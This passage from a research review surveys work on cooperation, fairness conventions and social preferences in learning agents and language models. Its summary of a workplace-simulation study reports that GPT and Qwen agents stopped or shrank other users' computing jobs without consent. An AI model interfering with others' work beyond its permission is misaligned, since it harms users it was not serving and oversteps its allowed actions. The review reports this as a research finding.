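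The method also worked in a game where a speaker uses 20 meaningless symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to. There are at least 6,840 possible languages with one symbol per landmark, and agents that had trained separately didn't understand each other. Imitation alone was enough for a speaker, which only has to match three landmarks to three symbols. A listener also has to learn to move, and it did well only when trained with both self-play and examples.

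In a version of Markov Stag Hunt, two selfish learners did not learn to hunt together in any run. Agents that also saw a moderate number of examples from hunters often did. Here the examples led the agent to a better equilibrium than self-play would have found, which is also the purpose of a prosociality weight. But the examples have to come from agents that already hunt, and Lerer and Peysakhovich had to create those agents by changing the rewards.

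In all three games, players have no temptation to exploit a cooperative partner, and the method assumes that the group has stable conventions. Lerer and Peysakhovich leave to future work social dilemmas in which the players must also agree on a convention.

### Different ideas of a fair split

Players find it harder to agree on a convention when each option favours a different player than when they have no preference, as with which side of the road to drive on. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two people who want to go to a concert together. If both choose Bach, the first gets 4 points and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they go to different concerts, neither gets anything.

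| Principle | What it recommends | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 |
| Best result for whoever gets less | Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 |
| Largest product of the two payoffs | Both follow the same coin toss | 3 (average) | 1.5 (average) |

Each principle is reasonable, and if both players follow the same one, neither can gain by deviating alone. But if one agent follows the first principle and the other follows the second, both get nothing. This problem doesn't show up in the usual test games, such as Coins, because they are symmetric.

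Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately with LOLA or a version of amTFT, then paired them. The amTFT agents defined cooperation as maximizing either total payoff or total payoff minus a penalty for inequality. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins, agents that had never met usually cooperated. In a repeated version of the concert game and an unequal version of Coins, amTFT agents did slightly worse than in self-play if they shared a definition of cooperation and much worse if they didn't. LOLA agents, which have no explicit definition, also clashed because different training runs settled on different concerts.

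In the unequal version of Coins, players can pick up some coins only together. Doing so always gives the largest total but benefits one player more. Each player can also pick up coins of their own colour alone, and an agent that dislikes inequality expects the player who benefits less to take some of these solo coins as compensation. The table shows scores for pairs of amTFT agents. A score of 0 means that cooperation failed completely, and 1 is the best result under one of the two principles.

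| | Second player: largest total | Second player: equality | Second player: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player: largest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| First player: equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| First player: accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the agents followed different fairness principles, one pairing scored 0.12 and the reverse pairing scored 0.92. This is probably because a conflict arises only if the player who benefits less expects compensation and the other doesn't accept this. Stastny and colleagues observed that amTFT agents punished some actions that followed a different fairness principle because they treated them as defection.

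The flexible agents in the last row and column accept either principle. Before punishing its partner, a flexible agent checks whether the partner is following the other principle. If so, the agent picks a principle again at random. In the worst pairing, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.91 when the first player was flexible, and to 0.69 when the second was.

A flexible agent can be exploited because it eventually adopts the principle of any partner that refuses to change. In the concert game, the choice between flexibility and stubbornness is a game of Chicken. If we ignore the rounds lost before the players agree, the first player averages 3 points when both are flexible, 4 as the only stubborn player, 2 as the only flexible one, and 0 when both insist on their favourite concert. Designers who want the best for their own agent therefore have a reason to make it stubborn, although they all do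 worse if everyone does this.

Being impossible to exploit also limits what two agents can earn together. Suppose the second agent's policy is part of an equilibrium in which both choose Stravinsky. The first agent then can't earn more than 2 per round against it, because otherwise it would have had a reason to leave that equilibrium. For the same reason, the second can't earn more than 1 against an agent committed to Bach. Even with perfect communication, two such agents would get at most 2 and 1.

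The experiments assume that the agents know each other's rewards and that the designer's list includes both principles. An inequity-averse agent could still mistake a person's behaviour for defection if that person had a third idea of fairness.

### Cooperating with people who don't know

People bring their own conventions, and they won't play thousands of practice games with an agent. In *Cooperating with Machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017) therefore looked for an algorithm that learns to cooperate within a few rounds. They compared 25 algorithms in a wide range of two-player games. Only S++ was among the best on every measure, but it did not cooperate reliably with people. It cooperated with them about as often as people cooperated with each other.

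They then created S#, a version of S++ that can exchange simple messages. It starts with a set of ready-made strategies and an aspiration level, which is an estimate of the average payoff it can earn. It considers only strategies that could reach this level, favours those that fit the plan its partner last proposed, and follows one of them for several rounds. It then adjusts its aspiration level to what it earned. Each strategy corresponds to a simple plan, so S# can tell its partner what it will try to do.

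Across three studies, 220 people played 472 games. In the last study, 66 people played Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which players do better by taking turns. Players couldn't tell from the interface whether their partner was a person or S#. In some games, players could choose messages from a fixed list at the start of each round.

Without messages, people didn't often cooperate with each other or with S#. With messages, mutual cooperation doubled in both kinds of pair. Many participants couldn't tell S# from a person, although it used more threats and people used more praise.

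Two copies of S# cooperated considerably more than two people did. People often broke off cooperation that was going well, which almost always lowered their own payoff, and many did not keep their promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if they had avoided both mistakes. *Learning in Repeated Games* (2014), an earlier experiment with 58 people, also found that an algorithm was more successful overall than the people it played with.

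S# has no social preference, since it chooses strategies by what it can earn itself. Like cooperative people, it makes clear what it will do and keeps cooperating once cooperation is established. A utility function such as Fehr and Schmidt's includes neither behaviour.

### Which agents do people want to play with?

A social preference may matter more when people can choose their partner. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had 501 people play Coins with agents that had trained only in self-play. The agents had an SVO of either 0° (selfish) or 45°, and only the 45° agents had learned to leave their partner's coins alone. Half of the agents acted as trained, while a "trembling hand" replaced about half of the others' actions with random ones.

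In the first study, 101 people played 12 one-minute games, three with each of the four agents, for 10 cents a point. They rated the 45° agents much warmer and the steady agents more competent. They said they preferred both 45° agents to both selfish ones, and the clumsy selfish agent to the steady selfish one. A steady selfish partner collects more coins of your colour, each of which costs you 20 cents.

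The second study, with 99 people, added 2 points to every reward so that nobody could lose money. In the third, 301 people each played one game with a single agent and then chose whether to play the next game with it or alone. Ratings of warmth and competence predicted this choice better than the points people had earned.

Some people could prefer an agent that leaves their coins alone because it may be easy to exploit. Profit is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the ratings helped predict preferences even after accounting for the scores. People may refuse to use an agent that seems cold, even if it earns them as much as a warmer one. This gives designers a reason to build in a social preference that tests such as Melting Pot miss.

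### When people know that their partner is a machine

Earlier research discussed in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* found that people cooperate significantly less with an artificial agent than with another person when they know which one they are playing with. Researchers call this *algorithm exploitation*. The paper's new experiments show that it does not occur in every culture. Machines can get people to cooperate in repeated games when people are unsure what they are playing with, as in Crandall and colleagues' last study. The high rates of cooperation with S# may therefore not carry over to situations where an agent has to identify itself.

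People may also respond differently to unfairness when they know their partner is a computer. In the earlier experiment with generous and extortionate programs, they cooperated less with the extortionate one than with the generous one only if they didn't know they were playing a computer.

These findings affect the dispositions in this research differently. An agent with a fixed prosociality weight of 0.5 is the most exposed because it keeps cooperating even with someone who exploits it. An inequity-averse agent might stop cooperating altogether. With α = β = 0.6 and the payoffs used earlier, it cooperates only if it expects its partner to do so at least 80 percent of the time. If people cooperated 85 percent of the time with each other but 70 percent with machines, this agent would cooperate only with a partner that treated it as a person.

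Conditional cooperation suits such partners better, because it can make exploitation unprofitable for anyone who cares about their own payoff, whatever they think of machines. How well it works still depends on what the agent expects at the start. The Zurich proportions of conditional cooperators and free riders describe how students treated other students. An agent that used them as its prior could be too trusting towards people who know it is a machine, and one correction is unlikely to work everywhere because behaviour varies between countries.

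A designer can therefore give an agent human-like preferences without assuming that people will treat it as they treat each other. Learning from a small sample of behaviour, as Lerer and Peysakhovich do, could produce better expectations, but the sample would have to show people playing with machines they know to be machines.

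## Do language models bring human social preferences with them?

The agents in earlier sections began with random behaviour, and any concern for others came from their designers or their training partners. A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in a vast body of human writing, which includes accounts of people sharing, bargaining and taking revenge, as well as textbooks that explain the Prisoner's Dilemma. Developers then adjust this *base model* in *post-training*, usually by training it to imitate example answers (*supervised fine-tuning*) and then rewarding it for answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Either the initial training or post-training could give the model a social disposition that nobody specified. Researchers can look for one by describing a game in words and asking the model for a move, without training it for each game.

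### Large differences between models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs from the first section. The models knew the number of rounds and saw the full history, and their moves were labelled with neutral letters such as J and F instead of "cooperate" and "defect".

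The models played similarly in contests and coordination games, but their cooperation rates in social dilemmas ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. The table gives percentages for three of the models.

| | Overall cooperation | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | In the last round |
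|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | under 2.7 |

Opus and Gemini play like conditional cooperators until the last round, when a partner can no longer respond to defection. People cooperate in 10 to 20 percent of last rounds. Affonso suggests that Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not reason backwards from the end of the game. Opus's results fit a player that treats the last round like any other. At its usual rates of reciprocity, Opus would cooperate 57 percent of the time in the last round if about 59 percent of its partners had cooperated in round nine.

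The overall cooperation rates are not strictly comparable because the models faced different opponents, and a reciprocating model's rate depends heavily on whom it plays. Nine of the more capable models, including Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, played only fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, once per pairing, while the other 16 also played each other.

Dispositions also change between versions. Cooperation fell from 50.3 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. In Google's models, it rose from 8.3 percent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent in Gemini 3 Flash. If human text alone produced these dispositions, we would expect much smaller differences, since developers train on similar text.

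### When the instructions are selfish

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four one-shot dilemmas, with instructions to maximise their own points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model nearly always defected. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though it usually kept its money in the public goods game. In Affonso's tests, however, four Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5, cooperated about 70 percent of the time.

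The two experiments differ in whether the game continues and in the goal the model is given. Models that defect when told to maximise their own points may only be following instructions. But a line of text may be enough to remove a language model's concern for its partner, whereas a prosocial agent with s = 0.5 keeps that concern regardless of instructions.

Tewolde and colleagues got models with the same selfish instructions to cooperate more by changing the rules of the game. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, the average payoff was 0.07 in one-shot games and 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, but only 0.23 to 0.32 when partners changed every round and players could see each other's records. It rose to 0.70 when players could hand their decision to a mediator, and to 0.80 when they could make binding agreements to pay each other for certain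 actions. The models mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs and almost never mentioned a dislike of inequality, so they can evidently cooperate without a social preference.

### What post-training changes

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three stages of seven openly available models, from the base model to the final version. Copies of each model played each other for 200 rounds. The table shows average cooperation in percent when players could see the last 40 rounds.

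| | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reward or preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, each token returns 0.8 to every player | 59.8 | 43.2 | 42.2 |
| Public goods, each token returns 0.4 | 57.2 | 33.7 | 31.4 |
| Donation, the others gain 2.4 times the cost | 54.3 | 15.9 | 11.7 |
| Donation, the others gain 1.1 times the cost | 54.3 | 13.4 | 8.7 |

Post-training lowered cooperation, mostly during supervised fine-tuning. The base models hardly responded to the payoffs, and in the donation game they cooperated only slightly more than half the time. Some of their cooperation may therefore reflect a poor grasp of the game, so the drop may not show that human text makes models prosocial and later training makes them selfish. The models were also small, with at most about 8 billion parameters.

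When Liu and colleagues showed players 40 past rounds of the game instead of two, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 after supervised fine-tuning and 11 in the final versions. An agent needs memory to reciprocate, but a longer memory also includes older defections.

### Does reasoning make models selfish?

A *reasoning model* writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared four such models with non-reasoning models from the same developers. Each model played each one-shot game 100 times. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

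| Direct model / reasoning model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

OpenAI and Google models with reasoning cooperated far less than those without it, while Claude models cooperated at similar rates either way. The paired models may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o work through a series of steps before it chose. With 15 steps, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96 to 33 percent. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step included a reminder to ensure self-interest, so the content of the steps may have pushed it towards defection.

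In repeated games, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points over ten rounds, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 did better than GPT-4o by free-riding, but groups with more o1 players earned less in total.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a public goods game with seven players and 15 rounds. In each round, players received 20 tokens and joined a group with or without sanctions. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among its members. Where sanctions were allowed, a player could spend a token to take three tokens from another member or give them one. The prompt did not give the players a goal.

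Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in the experiment on which the game was based. GPT-4o contributed 13.7, and the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini contributed 9.2 and 5.4. But Llama used about 17 rewards for every punishment, while people punished more often than they rewarded.

In one result that runs against the paper's title, the reasoning model o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings. It gave 9.3 tokens at the lowest setting, 11.1 at the middle and 12.6 at the highest, although contributions varied widely at the highest. The newer models in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment defected in one-shot games with or without reasoning, which further weakens the link between reasoning and defection. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on examples of reasoning.

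### Measuring a model's dislike of inequality

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates Fehr and Schmidt's weights for Google's model Gemma from its play in the ultimatum game. It reports an α (dislike of being behind) of about 0.45 and a β (dislike of being ahead) of about 0.54, and describes a β larger than α as the reverse of the human pattern. That is true of Fehr and Schmidt's original figures. But Gemma's α is close to the human average of 0.467 in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis, and β is also the larger weight there after they correct for selective publication.

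Although the estimated α of 0.45 looks human, it doesn't fit Gemma's behaviour well. Someone with that α should reject offers below about 24 percent, but Gemma reportedly accepted any positive offer.

A model may also predict its partner's behaviour but fail to use that prediction. Akata and colleagues (2023) studied this in GPT-4 in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 switched permanently to defection after its partner defected once. In a game like Bach-or-Stravinsky, where players can take turns getting their favourite, it could predict that its partner would alternate but did not alternate itself. It did better when asked to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. Adding a social preference would not have fixed the failure to alternate, because taking turns would already have raised GPT-4's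 own payoff.

### Training a model on moral rewards

Instead of relying on whatever disposition a model happens to have, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained one by reinforcement learning in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They used a small version of Gemma with 2 billion parameters and compared several rewards:

- Utilitarian: own payoff + partner's payoff.
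- Deontological (rule-based): −ξ for defecting if the partner cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
- Combined: own payoff + the deontological reward.

The utilitarian reward is equivalent to a prosociality weight of 0.5, so with the payoffs from the first section, the agent should cooperate with anyone. The deontological reward penalises defecting against a cooperator but does not favour either move against a defector, since both earn 0. With the combined reward, if ξ is above 2, the agent does better to cooperate with a partner that keeps cooperating and to defect against one that keeps defecting, much like tit-for-tat.

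Moral rewards could also make a model unlearn a selfish strategy from earlier training. Tennant and colleagues tested their models on four other matrix games, and some of the moral strategies carried over to several of these games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games are too similar to the training game to prove that the models generalise. An agent might have learned to prefer a particular move without learning why that move is good. Swapping the payoffs of the two moves would help test for this, because a utilitarian agent should then switch moves.

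Training on games may also affect a model's other judgements. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) trained larger models with similar rewards. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma's accuracy on a test of moral judgement fell from 78 to 66.5 percent, though a 9-billion-parameter version showed no such loss.

Developers can instead have a model imitate choices calculated from a utility function. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned one version of GPT-4o to imitate a selfish player and another to imitate a moral player, which gives equal weight to its own payoff and the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does. The moral version invested and returned money at high rates in trust games, but both versions proposed equal splits in the ultimatum game. A selfish proposer may offer an equal split if it expects responders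 to reject anything less, so the same offer can come from very different preferences.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning on a model's own payoffs consistently made models greedy, while a version of the shaping method Advantage Alignment taught them to reciprocate.

### Familiar games and changed wording

A model that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma may be recalling descriptions of the game from its training text. Labelling the moves with neutral letters hides their names, but payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 still strongly suggest which game it is. Tewolde and colleagues' models did best in this game, possibly because it is so common in their training text. But recall can't explain why models presumably trained on the same textbooks cooperate at such different rates.

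Sensitivity to wording is harder to dismiss. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested five models on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in five languages and at ten payoff scales. Any fixed set of Fehr and Schmidt's weights predicts the same choices at every scale, so none can describe a model whose cooperation depends on the scale.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a similar problem in a market game where only the sum of the agents' actions affects the price. Agents learned to cooperate when they saw each other's actions, but acted erratically when they saw only the sum, even though the sum contained everything relevant to their payoffs. The paper attributes this to a built-in sense of fairness, but confusion about an unfamiliar description would explain it just as well.

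Researchers can also use this sensitivity. In the Centipede Game, two players take turns deciding whether to end the game or continue for a larger joint payoff. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) reports that giving models a social value orientation brought their play in this game closer to people's. The disposition then comes from the researcher's description of a person, so the result makes the model more useful for simulating people but is weak evidence about the model's own preferences.

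### One agent for each user

How models play a game when given its payoff matrix may also be a poor guide to what they do in real tasks, where nobody lists the moves and payoffs. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested newer models in four simulated workplaces where several users need the same limited resource. They compared a single agent serving everyone with a team of agents, one for each user, that could send messages. The table shows results for two Claude models as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

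| Shared resource | Opus 5: one agent | Opus 5: one per user | Sonnet 5: one agent | Sonnet 5: one per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for a software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the fourth setting, where agents placed group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

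GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. The lower Claude rates fit the high cooperation rates of earlier Claude models in matrix games. But episodes with such interference usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario, and the Opus 5 team reached only 30 percent of the optimum.

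Much of the loss came from poor coordination. As computing teams grew from four to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own and telling it to rank jobs by value made teams of four and eight outperform the single agent. In the clinic, agents often offered urgent patients a later appointment or a place on a waiting list instead of moving a routine visit. Clearer booking instructions raised the Opus 5 team from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, also above the single agent.

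In the group bookings, the user's request was nearly always sent to the agent that completed the purchase, but it reached that agent's working context in only 47 to 67 percent of episodes. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. This did not make the agents care more about other users, but the Opus 5 team honoured the request in 73.1 percent of these reruns, compared with 45.5 percent when episodes were rerun without the block.

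Agents that run on the same model can also fail because they make similar choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs by dividing their requests well between shared resources. Groups running the model Sol completed 6.00 on average. This rose to 7.25 when each agent's prompt contained a different number, but fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. Agents made almost the same total number of requests for the main resource in these last two conditions. The different numbers helped because they led agents in the same group to choose differently.
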